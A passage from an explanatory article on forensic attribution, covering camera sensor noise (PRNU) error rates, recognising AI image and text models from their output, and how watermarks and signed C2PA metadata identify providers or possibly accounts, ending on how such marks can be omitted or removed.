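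A 5% false positive rate is far too high for criminal casework, as Loison and colleagues acknowledge, and even the best result in the table multiplies the odds that a phone is the right one by only about 19. The team used 5% because it had too little data to measure lower rates. No group had more than six phones, and the two smallest had only 40 comparisons with a wrong phone, where a 5% rate meant two false matches.

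The correction also assumes that the true source is among the phones tested. Suppose phone A took a photograph and scores 1,700 against it, phone B scores 1,580, and phones C and D score 1,500 each. For B, the average of the others is about 1,567, so its corrected score is 13, well below the threshold of 59 for the iOS 26.1 group.

If the police had seized B, C and D but never found A, the scores of the other two phones would average 1,500. B's corrected score would then rise to 80, making B a match even though neither B nor the photograph had changed. An investigator who does not know whether the real source is among the suspects' phones could therefore accuse the wrong owner. For this reason, Loison and colleagues say that the method is not yet suitable for operational use. They suggest that a fixed set of comparison phones, known not to belong to the suspect, might remove the problem.

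### Why validation has to be repeated

The error rates from the large 2009 test may well have been accurate for the cameras it covered, but they no longer applied once phone makers changed how phones process images before saving them. An examiner could not have spotted the problem from the score, because a PCE of 200 can come from a shared pattern as well as from matching sensors. The researchers found it by testing newer phones against others of the same model. These errors arose without anyone trying to deceive the examiner by removing or planting sensor noise.

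Anyone reporting an error rate for PRNU therefore has to specify more than the phone model. Apple's base pattern has changed with the iOS version and appears only in portrait mode, and the Mate 20 Pro's false matches depended on the resolution. For the iPhone 17 Pro Max, Loison and colleagues needed a threshold of 213 to hold false matches at 5% under iOS 26.0.1, but 1,527 under iOS 26.1. Differences in what people photographed may explain part of that gap, and both groups were small. Still, a software update might change a phone's error rate even if its sensor stays the same.

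The problem is not necessarily fixed in new models either. Samsung seems to have removed the diagonal pattern from its newer Galaxy S phones, but the mid-range A56, released in 2025, still has one.

Iuliani and colleagues call for researchers to keep testing PRNU on new devices. For an individual case, the most relevant test would use several phones of the suspect's model, with the same software and camera settings used for the disputed photograph. The examiner would usually need to get those details from metadata, which may be missing. Where the scores for right and wrong phones overlap heavily, as they did on the worst models, testing more phones would measure the error rate more precisely but would not produce a threshold that separates the two groups.

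## Can a model be recognised from its output alone?

Phone software adds patterns to every photograph, which make it harder for an examiner to identify one particular phone. An investigator trying to identify an AI model looks for a very similar kind of pattern, one that comes from software and appears wherever that software runs. Under good conditions, researchers can use such patterns to pick the right image generator out of 25 almost every time. They do much worse when the images have passed through social media or the generators are closely related.

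### Why generators leave traces

Most current image generators first create a compressed version of the picture, which a decoder then expands to full size (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *Not the Scalar, but Its Evolution*). A picture 1,024 pixels wide might start as a grid 128 numbers wide. The decoder supplies the missing fine detail using the same filters across the whole picture. Training sets the numbers in those filters, so two separately trained decoders fill in detail slightly differently, whatever the picture shows.

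Livne and colleagues confirmed that the trace lies in the fine detail. Their classifier still recognised generators after they removed the broad shapes and colours that make up most of what a viewer sees, but failed when they removed the finest detail. They then added the fine detail from one generator's image to a real photograph, another generator's image and a plain grey field. The stronger they made the detail, the more often the classifier attributed the result to the generator that the detail came from. Cutting the detail into blocks eight pixels wide and shuffling them weakened the effect but did not eliminate it.

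That shuffling would make PRNU unusable, because PRNU is a map of individual pixels and the examiner has to line up two copies of it. A generator's trace is a texture, and any small piece of the image contains much of it.

Text and code carry a different kind of trace. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and picks one of the likely ones. Models trained differently tend to use different words and constructions. *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (Bisztray, Gruschka and colleagues, 2025) lists further clues in code, including the length of variable names, the placement of brackets, the frequency of comments and how deeply loops are nested.

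### Naming an image's generator from a list

The usual method is to train a classifier on images of known origin. Livne and colleagues used 750 training images from each generator. Their software cuts an image into squares 64 pixels wide, which gives 256 squares for a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. A small neural network scores each square for every generator on the list. The software then averages the scores and picks the generator with the highest average. In a trial with 20 generators and only 75 training images from each, it identified the right generator 86.9% of the time from a single square and 98.6% of the time from the average of all the squares.

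The 98.9% accuracy on 25 generators came from DRAGON, a collection in which every generator received the same captions and ran with its default settings. On OpenFake, a collection of images found in the wild from 27 generators, accuracy was 95.0%. That is still very good, but the error rate is more than four times as high.

The software can give no answer when its two highest scores are close together, since the image may come from a generator that is not on its list. Livne and colleagues used this rule in an open-set test with 17 known and ten unknown generators, repeated with five random divisions of the 27. Their measure, AU-OSCR, combines how many images from known generators the software identifies correctly with how many from unknown generators it wrongly attributes to a known one, across all possible thresholds. The average score was 0.875, where 1 is perfect. Because this score covers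 every threshold, it does not show the false positive rate at any particular one.

Older open-set results may overstate how well attribution works on current generators. *Unknown Aware AI-Generated Content Attribution* (2026) points out that most of that work used generative adversarial networks, an earlier type of generator that is usually easier to attribute than diffusion models and commercial systems.

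*Face-trace* sorts rejected pictures of synthetic faces into groups that may each come from one unknown generator. When Livne and colleagues grouped images from ten generators their classifier had never seen, the software found seven groups, merging closely related generators. An investigator might therefore link several fake pictures to the same kind of generator before anyone can name it, much as an examiner can match tracking dots that nobody has deciphered.

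*Attribution as Retrieval* avoids training a classifier from scratch for each new generator by keeping a small library of example images from each one. Its software keeps only the last three binary digits of each pixel's colour values, which removes most of the visible content and leaves something close to noise. A neural network turns what remains into a list of numbers, and the software names the generator of the library image with the most similar numbers. An examiner can show the matching images to a court more easily than a classifier's scores.

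The accuracy is much lower, though. With ten examples per generator, the closest match was right 54.0% of the time on GenImage, a collection covering eight generators and real photographs, where guessing would score 11.1%. Accuracy varied widely by generator, with 98.5% for BigGAN, an older one, but 23.6% for Stable Diffusion 1.4. On a second collection, WildFake, the method scored 62.3%, but only after the researchers had grouped DALL-E, Imagen, Stable Diffusion and Midjourney together because some models leave similar noise. These four come from different companies, so an investigator with a correct match to that group still would not know which company to approach.

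Accuracy can be higher than this even with few examples. Livne and colleagues gave their network, which they had trained on other generators, ten examples from each of nine GenImage sources, and it identified the source correctly 72% of the time.

### Compression, resizing and unfamiliar subjects

The trace lies in fine detail, so anything that removes fine detail can remove the trace. *ImageAttributionBench* (Mou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with about 640,000 images, 31 generators and 13 attribution methods. The table gives the average accuracy of all 13 methods and the individual results for PatchForensics and Omni-DFA. PatchForensics relies on small pieces of the image, as Livne and colleagues' classifier does. Omni-DFA had the best average accuracy on degraded images.

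| Treatment of the image | Average of 13 methods | PatchForensics | Omni-DFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4% | 93.8% | 97.2% |
| Reduced to half size | 80.5% | 89.2% | 96.4% |
| Reduced to quarter size | 59.5% | 60.2% | 79.0% |
| JPEG, quality 65 | 45.8% | 14.6% | 96.1% |
| JPEG, quality 30 | 36.3% | 12.2% | 83.8% |
| Strong blur | 42.1% | 44.2% | 95.6% |
| Very strong blur | 19.4% | 10.2% | 89.0% |

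Ordinary JPEG compression, at quality 65, reduced PatchForensics to about one correct answer in seven but barely affected Omni-DFA. Mou and colleagues attribute Omni-DFA's resilience to training on altered images. Livne and colleagues also included compressed, blurred and resized images in training, and their classifier performed well on moderately damaged images while losing less than one percentage point on clean ones. Mou and colleagues shrank or cropped every image to 256 by 256 pixels before testing, which may have removed detail that a method working at full size could have used.

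Robustness to compression did not help with unfamiliar subjects. Mou and colleagues trained each method on pictures of one subject (cats, human faces or bedrooms) and tested it on nine others. On undamaged images, average accuracy fell from 90.4% to 45.6%, and Omni-DFA's fell to 39.8%. When the images were also degraded, the average was 24.2%. A standard network trained on cats did better on dogs and wild animals than on less similar subjects. The methods had evidently learned something about how each generator draws a cat, as well as the trace it leaves in every image.

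The invented picture of the councillor in a car park could easily have both problems. Accuracy measured on a collection of portraits would therefore be a poor guide to whether the model behind this picture could be recognised.

### Testing for a suspected model

An investigator who already suspects a particular model can use part of that model to test the disputed image. Wang and colleagues use its autoencoder, which consists of the decoder and a matching encoder that compresses pictures. They pass the image through it twice and record what changes each time. An image produced by the same decoder tends to change in a characteristic way.

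The software splits each set of changes into 16 bands, from coarse to fine detail, for each of the three colours. For every band it calculates:

*z* = log(energy of the first change) − log(energy of the second change)

"Energy" here means the total squared size of the change. If the first pass changes a band by 8 units of energy and the second by 2, *z* is log 4, or about 1.4. Each image has 48 such numbers. The software compares them with the numbers for 100 known images from the suspected model and with those for images from other sources. The final score has the form of a log-likelihood ratio. It is the logarithm of the probability of the 48 numbers if the suspected model made the image, minus the logarithm of their probability if another source did.

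Using a ratio for each band makes the test more robust. If compression halves the energy of both changes in a band, *z* stays the same. Earlier tests of this type added up all the bands first, so a change in the balance between coarse and fine detail could alter their result.

Wang and colleagues tested seven generators that anyone can download. On untouched images, the true positive rate was 99.9% at a false positive rate of 1%. On images that had passed through Facebook, Telegram or WeChat, it was 71%. An examiner would not know how a picture was processed, so the team also fixed one threshold for each model in advance. On the platform images, these thresholds gave a true positive rate of 66% and a false positive rate of 0.7%.

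These results depended on having reference images from every rival generator in the test. The true positive rate on platform images fell from 71% to 52% when the references came only from outside sources, and to 26% when they came only from the suspected model. An investigator who does not know which other generators could have made an image should expect rates closer to the lower figures.

The same scores can identify which of the seven generators made an image. They were correct for 99.8% of untouched images and 87% of platform images. Some of the mistakes pointed to the wrong company. For example, the test attributed 13% of platform images from Black Forest Labs' FLUX.2 to Stability AI's Stable Diffusion 3.5.

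The test became less reliable when images were altered repeatedly. Wang and colleagues measured how often an image from the suspected model scored higher than one from another source, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. The figure was 98% after one moderate alteration, 86% after two and 64% after three. The test may therefore fail on a picture that someone has resized, saved again and reposted.

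Anyone can run the test on a downloadable model, because its autoencoder is public, but there may be no provider with a log of its users. To test a closed commercial model, an investigator would need the company's cooperation, and a company willing to cooperate could search its log instead.

### Text and code

Bisztray and colleagues had eight language models write C programs for the same 4,000 tasks, for a total of 32,000 programs. They trained a classifier on 80% of the programs and tested it on the rest. It distinguished GPT-4.1 from GPT-4o, two closely related OpenAI models, 97.56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When it had to choose among five models from different companies, it was right 95.40% of the time.

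That is impressive because the models learned from overlapping collections of public code. But the tasks were variations on only 300 templates, such as sorting a list of a given length, so some test programs may have closely resembled training programs. Real malicious code may also combine work from several models and a human programmer, or reach the investigator only in compiled form. Bisztray and colleagues note that a human programmer's style can survive compilation, though with less accurate attribution.

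Any method based on style works better on longer texts. Suppose each word of a text makes one model 2% more likely than another as the source, and treat the words as independent. After 20 words, the likelihood ratio is 1.02²⁰, or about 1.5, which is very weak evidence. After 500 words, it is 1.02⁵⁰⁰, or about 20,000. A real text would provide less evidence than this because its words are not independent: the subject and the prompt influence many of them at once. Still, the calculation shows why a two-sentence threat is hard to attribute, even if the same model's essays are easy to recognise.

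Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, found a trace that needs only one token. It lies in the probabilities behind the choice of that token. Just before a language model produces its output, it scales its internal numbers to a fixed length, which puts them on the surface of a sphere with many dimensions. The last layer then converts them into a score for every token in the vocabulary. In simplified form:

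scores = *W*(*γ* ⊙ *x* + *β*)

Here *x* is the point on the sphere, *γ* stretches it, *β* shifts it, *W* is the matrix that produces the scores, and ⊙ means multiplying two lists number by number. The calculation turns the sphere into an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, whose shape depends on the model. To test an output, an examiner reverses the calculation and checks whether the result has length 1.

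Finlayson and colleagues tried this on OLMo 2, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and gpt-oss, four models with public weights. The true source always fitted best, by several orders of magnitude. The check even distinguished the final OLMo 2 from the version saved just before it.

The signature is also hard to fake. Every known method requires working out the ellipsoid's shape from the model's outputs. The computing time for this grows with the sixth power of the number of dimensions, so doubling the dimensions multiplies the time by 64. Finlayson and colleagues call the signature only "forgery-resistant" because they cannot rule out a faster method.

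An investigator who has only a letter or a social media post cannot use this check. The text contains only the chosen words, but the check needs the probabilities of the whole vocabulary at a given step. It also needs *W*, *γ* and *β*, which a company with a closed model keeps secret. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that a provider could share these numbers with a trusted third party, who could verify that an output came from the model. That would help settle a dispute if somebody had saved the probabilities.

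### Copies, relatives and updates

Unlike two camera sensors, exact copies of a model leave the same trace, so none of these methods, including the ellipsoid check, can distinguish between people who have downloaded the same weights. The closest counterpart in camera forensics is identifying a camera's make and model. Livne and colleagues point out that examiners have long done this with classifiers that vote on small pieces of a photograph.

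An image's traces may not identify even the model that made it. Developers often build a new generator around an existing decoder, and its images then carry that decoder's traces. When Livne and colleagues sorted 27 generators by the similarity of their traces, HiDream fell among the Flux models because it uses the Flux autoencoder. HiDream and Flux come from different companies, so an investigator who relied on the shared traces could request records from the wrong one.

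Wang and colleagues' test is especially likely to confuse models that share an autoencoder, because it examines only that component. The Medium, Large and Large Turbo versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 have identical autoencoders. When the test compared Medium with Large, an image from the suspected model outscored one from the other model only 50% to 55% of the time, depending on the reference images. Guessing would give 50%. In comparisons involving Large Turbo, the figure was 65% to 77%.

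Related models are easier to tell apart when the examiner has examples from each. DRAGON includes fine-tuned models, models distilled from others (trained to reproduce their outputs) and about ten that share one autoencoder, yet the classifier trained on all 25 generators was right 98.9% of the time. Identification is harder when the examiner has no examples from a related model, and some models will always be missing because anyone can make a private fine-tune.

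Distillation could mislead an investigator in text too, because a language model trained on the outputs of another company's model may pick up its phrasing. An examiner who relied on style could then name the wrong company. The ellipsoid check should still work, because the new model has its own last layer. But the check can't distinguish a fine-tuned model from its parent if the developer changed only the earlier layers, since both then have exactly the same ellipsoid.

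Model updates cause a problem that phone software updates also cause in camera forensics. A provider can replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name, so the examiner's reference examples may come from the wrong version. The results for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o show that even closely related versions can have distinguishable styles. Once examples of a new generator exist, it can be added to a classifier quickly. Livne and colleagues added ten in about two minutes of computing, although their classifier then named those ten correctly only 85% of the time. To identify a version that the provider has already withdrawn, an investigator would need an archive of dated outputs.

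A user's settings may also affect the trace. Livne and colleagues tested only one known configuration of each DRAGON generator, so they cannot say how much of the trace comes from the weights and how much from settings such as the number of processing steps, which many users of downloaded models can change.

### When a match is a lead and when it is evidence

In the fixed-threshold result for platform images, the true positive rate is 66% and the false positive rate is 0.7%, so a match multiplies the odds that an image came from the matched generator by about 96. If the investigator starts with seven equally likely generators, a match raises the odds for one of them from 1:6 to about 16:1. With a hundred, a match raises the odds only to about even.

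A classifier's answer is good enough for a lead. If it attributes the councillor's picture to a commercial generator, the investigator has a reason to approach that company first. A matching entry in the company's log would be much stronger evidence than the classifier's answer. If the company finds nothing, the investigator has lost some time and can try the next one. A classifier can also provide a lead for code, provided the program is long enough and the likely models are among the classifier's candidates.

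Recognising a model from its output alone is not reliable enough to support an accusation without other evidence. Wang and colleagues compared each model with 3,500 images it had not made, but these came from only six other generators and one collection of photographs. More images from the same sources would make the measured error rate more precise, but would not show how the test would perform on a new generator. If that generator had the same autoencoder as the suspected model, the test might wrongly attribute most of its images to that model.

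An image test could provide stronger evidence in a narrower dispute. Suppose a company denies that its generator made a picture, the original file is available, and the only realistic alternatives are three known models with different decoders. An examiner could test all four models under the same conditions and report a meaningful error rate. A clear mismatch could be just as useful, for instance if it indicated that the picture did not come from the only generator a suspect could access.

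For text, the ellipsoid check is the strongest candidate for showing which model produced an output, if someone has kept the probabilities and can show that they belong to the disputed text. Even then, it would identify only a set of weights.

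## How do watermarks and signed metadata name a model or a user?

A company that runs an AI model can make its outputs recognisable by adding a watermark or signed metadata to each one, rather than relying on accidental traces. The marks in wide use today identify the provider and sometimes the model. The same techniques could also identify the customer if the text is long enough or the image is large enough.

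### How a text watermark works

A language model normally picks each token at random, weighted by the probabilities it has calculated. A text watermark makes the pick depend on a secret key. Google's version, SynthID-Text, picks the token through a tournament among candidates, as Rijo describes in *Explaining SynthID* (2026).

This example is simplified to one round and whole words. Suppose a model has written "The councillor denied the" and gives "claim" a probability of 40%, "allegation" 30%, "accusation" 20% and "charge" 10%. The software draws two candidates with those probabilities, say "claim" and "allegation". It then computes a score of 0 or 1 for each candidate from the secret key, the preceding words and the candidate itself. The scores look like coin flips to anyone without the key. If "claim" scores 0 and "allegation" scores 1, the software writes "allegation". If the scores are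 equal, it picks one at random.

When the two candidates differ, the winner scores 1 three-quarters of the time, because it scores 0 only if both candidates do. When both draws produce the same word, the score is a plain coin flip. In this example the draws differ 70% of the time, so the chance that the next word scores 1 is:

0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.675

In text written without the key, the chance is 0.5.

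On average, the tournament leaves each word's probability unchanged. "Claim" wins automatically when both draws produce it, which happens 16% of the time. It meets a different word 48% of the time and wins half of those contests, which brings its total to 40%, its original probability. Google also checked whether watermarking reduced quality in practice. Rijo reports that across nearly 20 million live responses from Google's Gemini assistant, users gave marked and unmarked answers a thumbs-up about equally often.

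The detector needs the key and the text, but not the model or the prompt. It recalculates each word's score and counts the ones. Suppose words in a marked text score 1 only about 60% of the time, because often only a few words fit. A marked text of 200 words would then have about 120 ones, compared with about 100 in an unmarked text. An unmarked text reaches 120 by chance about three times in 1,000. With 1,000 words, the marked text would have about 600 ones, which an unmarked text reaches about once in seven billion times. SynthID-Text runs several rounds for each token, so it can collect more evidence per word than in this example.

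The mark is weak wherever one next word is almost certain. After "The capital of France is", both draws will almost always produce "Paris", so the word gives no evidence about the key. The watermark also depends on how the software randomly picks words. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, several older Claude models may not reliably carry the mark if a customer changes the settings that control this step.

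OpenAI has published test results for its text watermark, textGrain. For passages of 200 tokens, the detector caught about 80% of marked text at a target false positive rate of 1%, as Rijo reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (2026). A match at those rates multiplies the odds that OpenAI's model wrote the passage by about 80. That is enough for a lead, but changing a quarter of the words cuts detection to 17%.

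### How an image watermark works

Google adds its image watermark after the generator has finished the picture. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, describe two neural networks that Google trains for the job. An encoder makes small changes to the picture, and a decoder later looks for them. During training, software damages the marked pictures before the decoder sees them, for example by cropping or compressing them. In simplified form, the goal is:

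*g*(*τ*(*f*(*x*, *c*))) = *c*, while *f*(*x*, *c*) looks the same as *x*

Here *x* is the picture, *c* is the payload, *f* is the encoder, *τ* is the damage and *g* is the decoder. The encoder learns to make changes that people do not notice but the decoder can still read after the damage.

A stronger watermark survives more damage and can hold more bits, but is easier to see. StegaStamp, an academic watermark that Gowal and colleagues used for comparison, survived many kinds of damage very well but left the most visible blemishes. Nearly uniform images are also harder to mark because they have no detail to hide the changes, and Gowal and colleagues note that a provider can choose to leave such images unmarked.

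The encoder works on finished pictures, so Google and its partners can use the same one for every image generator they run. If Google built the mark into each generator instead, it might need a different detector for every model. But finding a shared watermark does not, by itself, identify the model. To identify it, the provider has to put the model's name in the payload or rely on metadata.

The decoder returns a score for the presence of a mark separately from the payload, so it can detect a marked picture even when the payload is unreadable. Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O, the variant for outside partners, on 10,000 photographs with 30 kinds of alteration, setting the threshold for a false positive rate of 0.1%. When the strength of each alteration varied at random, the decoder found 99.98% of marked images. In the hardest test, which combined several alterations at full strength,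 SynthID-O found 98.06% of marked images, while the best rival, Meta's Watermark Anything, found 55.96%.

A watermark match in the test with random strengths multiplies the odds by about 1,000, compared with about 96 for the best fixed-threshold test of intrinsic traces on platform images. The watermark has an advantage because the provider designed it to survive. However, the watermark figure comes from Google's own results for the partner variant, and the company has not published rates for its public detector.

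### Signed metadata

C2PA is a standard maintained by an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. A file that follows it carries a manifest, a block of data with statements about things such as the issuer, model and time, which OpenAI's checker can return. According to OpenAI, camera makers and news organisations also use the standard, so a manifest does not necessarily mean that AI was involved.

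To make a manifest, the provider's software writes the statements and calculates a hash of the picture, a short number that changes if even one pixel does. The software signs the statements and the hash with a private key that only the provider holds. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which comes in a certificate that names the provider. If someone changes the picture or the recorded time, the check fails. An editing program that supports C2PA can add a new signed manifest that refers to the old one, so the file keeps a history of its changes.

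A valid signature is stronger evidence than a watermark score, because nobody can practically produce one without the private key. What it proves depends on what the provider signed. For example, Anthropic attaches manifests to files that Claude generates or processes, including files that someone else originally made.

The manifest is also easy to lose. A screenshot copies the pixels into a new file, which has no manifest. A website that shrinks or recompresses an upload may also discard its metadata. If the site copied the old manifest into the new file, the hash would no longer match the altered picture, so the site would have to sign a new manifest that refers to the original.

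OpenAI uses both watermarks and signed metadata on images, as it explains in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). The C2PA standard lets a provider link the two by storing a copy of the signed metadata, called a manifest. A checker can then use the watermark in the image to find that copy.

### From one mark per provider to one per user

A payload of *n* bits can distinguish 2ⁿ accounts, so 30 bits are enough for about a billion. SynthID-O can hold 136 bits in a 512-by-512-pixel image, enough for four copies of a 30-bit account number.

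Reading every bit correctly is harder than detecting the mark. The table shows the image size each system works with and the average number of bits its decoder got wrong. Guessing would get half of them wrong. The results are from Gowal and colleagues' tests with full-strength alterations and no error correction.

| Watermark | Image size in pixels | Payload in bits | Average wrong bits |
|---|---|---|---|
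| SynthID-O | 512 × 512 | 136 | 2.6 |
| Watermark Anything | 256 × 256 | 32 | 4.8 |
| TrustMark-Q | 256 × 256 | 100 | 18 |
| InvisMark | 256 × 256 | 100 | 25 |
| VideoSeal 1.0 | 256 × 256 | 256 | 42 |

SynthID-O got 98.07% of bits right in this test. If errors were independent, a 30-bit account number would come through intact 56% of the time (0.9807³⁰). If the provider wrote the number three times and took a majority vote on each bit, as an examiner can with repeated copies of printer dots, the whole number would survive 97% of the time. But errors probably cluster in the most badly damaged pictures, where a vote would help less.

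Three copies of the 30-bit number use 90 bits and leave 46. The provider should use some of those for an error check, so the decoder can reject a damaged number. With a billion customers, nearly every 30-bit number would belong to somebody, so without the check a single wrong bit would usually point to another real account.

Text has much less room for a payload, so a provider can give each customer a separate key, rather than embed a payload under one shared key, and later test which key fits. *SAEMARK* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a method. The customer's key sets a target number for each sentence. The software has the model write several versions of the sentence, measures how narrowly each one concentrates on a few concepts, and keeps the version closest to the target. With 50 versions, at least one comes close enough more than 99% of the time, compared with 61% for ten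 versions. The method works with any language model, but the model may have to write each sentence 50 times.

To identify the customer, the detector tries every key and chooses the best fit. At a false positive rate of 1% on English text, Yu and colleagues report an F1 score of 99.7%, a measure that penalises both missed marks and false alarms. If the 1% rate applied to each key separately, a search through a billion keys would produce about ten million false matches for every text.

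Every extra key adds to the risk of a false match, as every extra displacement does in a camera comparison. If each of *N* keys has a very small false positive rate of *p*, the overall rate is about *N* × *p*. To keep the overall rate at one in a million with a billion keys, *p* has to be 10⁻¹⁵.

That is less demanding than it seems, because evidence builds up quickly as a text gets longer. The table applies the earlier example, where 60% of marked words score 1, to searches of different sizes. The last column gives the text length at which the detector would catch half of all marked texts.

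| Keys tested | False positive rate allowed per key | Words needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1 million | about 560 |
| 6 | 1 in 6 million | about 650 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 10¹⁵ | about 1,580 |

Searching a billion accounts instead of one requires text only about 2.8 times as long. Keeping the overall error rate down to one in a million across a billion accounts means an error rate of one in 10¹⁵ per account, which corresponds to about 50 bits. Thirty of those bits pick out the account, and the other 20 account for the one-in-a-million limit. The search would require about 1.6 trillion word scores, which a large company could manage.

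SAEMARK uses each sentence as a separate piece of evidence. By a rough calculation from the paper's figures, an unrelated sentence comes close enough to its target to count as a match about a quarter of the time. Since (¼)²⁵ is about 10⁻¹⁵, singling out one customer in a billion would take around 25 sentences, all of them matching. A provider could therefore use either kind of mark to trace a long article to an account, but not a two-sentence threat. If investigators already had six suspected accounts, a page or two of text might be enough.

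### When a text counts as the provider's own

Those error rates don't define what counts as a correct match. If someone asks a model to copy out a page of *The Hobbit*, the model produces the page, but the provider can hardly claim the text as its own.

In *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models*, Song and Shahabi (2025) define correct attribution using a ledger, a complete record of every prompt and response. A text is attributable to a provider only if it matches part of a response in that provider's ledger, exactly or within a set number of changes. A watermark detector produces a false positive if it accepts a text that fails this test, and a false negative if it rejects one that passes.

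The definition also excludes some text that is in the ledger. Under Song and Shahabi's soundness condition, a text that somebody fixed in advance must have a negligible chance of becoming attributable, whatever prompts they use. The provider therefore has to exclude passages that the model was very likely to produce in response to the prompt, such as the page of *The Hobbit* and common phrases. A tournament watermark behaves in roughly the same way, because a model that is copying has almost no choice of words and leaves almost no evidence of the key.

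Researchers had usually required only that a detector not flag text written independently of the secret key. Song and Shahabi consider this requirement too narrow because people now often read and reuse AI text. A journalist may have read dozens of watermarked press releases before writing an article. Under the ledger definition, the article is attributable to the AI provider only if it closely matches a recorded response.

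The definition is a demanding standard for watermarks. Song and Shahabi show that one cryptographic construction meets it for an idealised model that chooses every token by a fair coin flip. Real language models do not choose tokens so evenly, so the result does not automatically apply to them.

A provider that kept a complete record of its outputs could search it to trace any one of them. Song and Shahabi give several reasons why a provider might not keep one. A leak would expose private conversations, some business services promise not to retain any data, and a public checker would need constant access to the whole record. A watermark is meant to make outputs traceable without such a record.

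A partial record can still help confirm a mark. Gowal and colleagues explored keeping a compact numerical summary of each generated image. A provider could then require a disputed image both to carry the right payload and to match a stored summary. They expect a provider to keep the summaries only for a limited time, because storage costs money and false matches increase as the database grows.

The ledger definition suits ownership claims better than criminal investigations. Suppose a blackmailer writes a threat and asks a model to copy it out neatly. Under the soundness condition, the threat is not attributable to the provider, which is reasonable because the blackmailer wrote it. But any log the provider keeps still connects the threat to an account, so an investigator should not ignore the log just because the text has no watermark.

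### Which marks are in use

OpenAI began attaching C2PA metadata to images in 2024. On 19 May 2026, it announced that its products conformed to the C2PA standard, so other platforms could recognise its metadata. It also said it was adding SynthID to images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its API, which lets other companies' software use its models. It extended SynthID to audio in July.

Rijo reports that only selected journalists, media professionals and researchers could use Google's SynthID Detector site until its public launch, which Kohli announced on 7 October 2026. For video and audio, the site shows which segments carry a mark. It recognises marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, but other companies use SynthID too. In May, Google named the voice company ElevenLabs as an adopter.

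Google says more than 180 billion images and videos now carry its SynthID watermark (gen-ai.news, *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks*, 2026), up from just over 100 billion in May. These figures don't measure how many AI images lack the watermark, including those from generators that people run privately.

Text watermarks spread in the second half of 2026, after new European rules took effect. Anthropic marks text from its supported Claude models worldwide, including when customers use them through another company's cloud service. ACS, Australia's professional association for computing, reports that Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID. *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that OpenAI is introducing the textGrain watermark for ChatGPT and Codex users in the European Union, and that API customers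 anywhere can turn it on.

| Output | Mark | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Google images, video and audio | SynthID | Anyone |
| OpenAI images | C2PA and SynthID | Anyone |
| OpenAI audio | SynthID | Anyone |
| OpenAI text, mainly in the EU | textGrain | Researchers first |
| Claude text | Version of SynthID | Approved organisations |
| Files generated by Claude | C2PA | Anyone |

Law enforcement agencies, regulators, news media and independent researchers are among the organisations that can apply to use Anthropic's text detector. OpenAI states in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* that it is starting with researchers. A local journalist may therefore be unable to check a suspicious letter, even if it carries a mark.

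### Do the marks identify an account?

No public checker, including OpenAI's and Google's, returns the name or number of an account.

A detector can decode a payload without showing it to the public, so the companies may be able to read more than the public can. SynthID-O has ample room for an account number. Gowal and colleagues write that the payload lets Google serve different models, users and kinds of deployment, and that it has to distinguish between customers when several companies share the watermarking service. They do not say whether Google's own products write an account number into it. OpenAI documents what its checker reports, but not what the SynthID payload in its images contains.

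InfoQ (2026), a software news site, reports that Claude's text watermark does not encode the customer's identity, the prompt or details of the conversation. Anthropic's help page does not cover this. There is no public evidence that any of these marks identifies an account, but Google and OpenAI have not ruled it out.

A provider that keeps full logs may not need an account number in the mark, because it can search the logs for the disputed output. The number would matter more if the provider had deleted its own copy of the output but kept its customer list, because copies elsewhere would still contain the number that identifies the account.

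Printer manufacturers marked the individual machine from the start. The DocuColor's eight-digit serial number holds about 27 bits, and numbering a billion accounts would take about 30. The manufacturers did not advertise this, but EFF worked it out by comparing repeated printouts. Outsiders would find it much harder to repeat that experiment with SynthID, because Google designed the watermark to vary with the picture, and two customers who enter the same prompt will usually get different pictures.

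## How much does a mark prove if it can be removed, copied or misread?

Relying on marks can mislead an investigator in four ways. The source may never have marked its output, someone may have removed the mark, someone may have planted a mark on another person's work, or the detector may be wrong. Missing marks mostly help guilty people avoid discovery, while planted marks and false alarms can lead an investigator to an innocent person.

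### Sources that leave no mark

The Dresden researchers found no tracking codes on pages from Brother, Samsung or Tektronix printers, according to The Register's *German researchers defeat printers' doc-tracking dots*. A page without yellow dots may come from one of those machines, an inkjet or a printer using only black, or it may carry a different kind of code.

Camera makers do not add PRNU, so they cannot choose to leave it out. AI watermarks are much easier to omit, at least for people who run a model themselves. Software around the model adds marks such as SynthID, and someone who downloads the weights controls that software and can switch the marking off. Developers can instead train a mark into the weights, as *MetaSeal* (Zhou, Ding and colleagues, 2025) notes, but the user can then alter the weights.

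*Reject and Report* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by assuming a closed service, where users submit prompts and receive only marked images. Its results, described below, don't apply to a model on somebody's own computer. If the councillor's enemy used such a model with the marking off, no public watermark check would find a mark in the fake photograph, even though nobody had tampered with it.

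Visible labels are a poor guide to where content came from, even for commercial products. In August 2026, Google began letting users remove the visible watermark from its AI content, though the invisible one remains (Bonk, 2026, *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content*).

### Removing a mark

Deda, the Dresden team's software for reading tracking dots, can also hide what they encode by adding dots that fit the printer's pattern but make the code meaningless. An examiner may still see that the page has dots, and perhaps that someone has tampered with them, but can't read the serial number. The team was concerned that a printer could expose an activist in a dictatorship, and The Register presented the tool as good news for whistleblowers.

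The tool can mask only the patterns it recognises. It missed the dots from dys2p's Canon copier, so a whistleblower who relied on it with that copier would have handed over a marked page.

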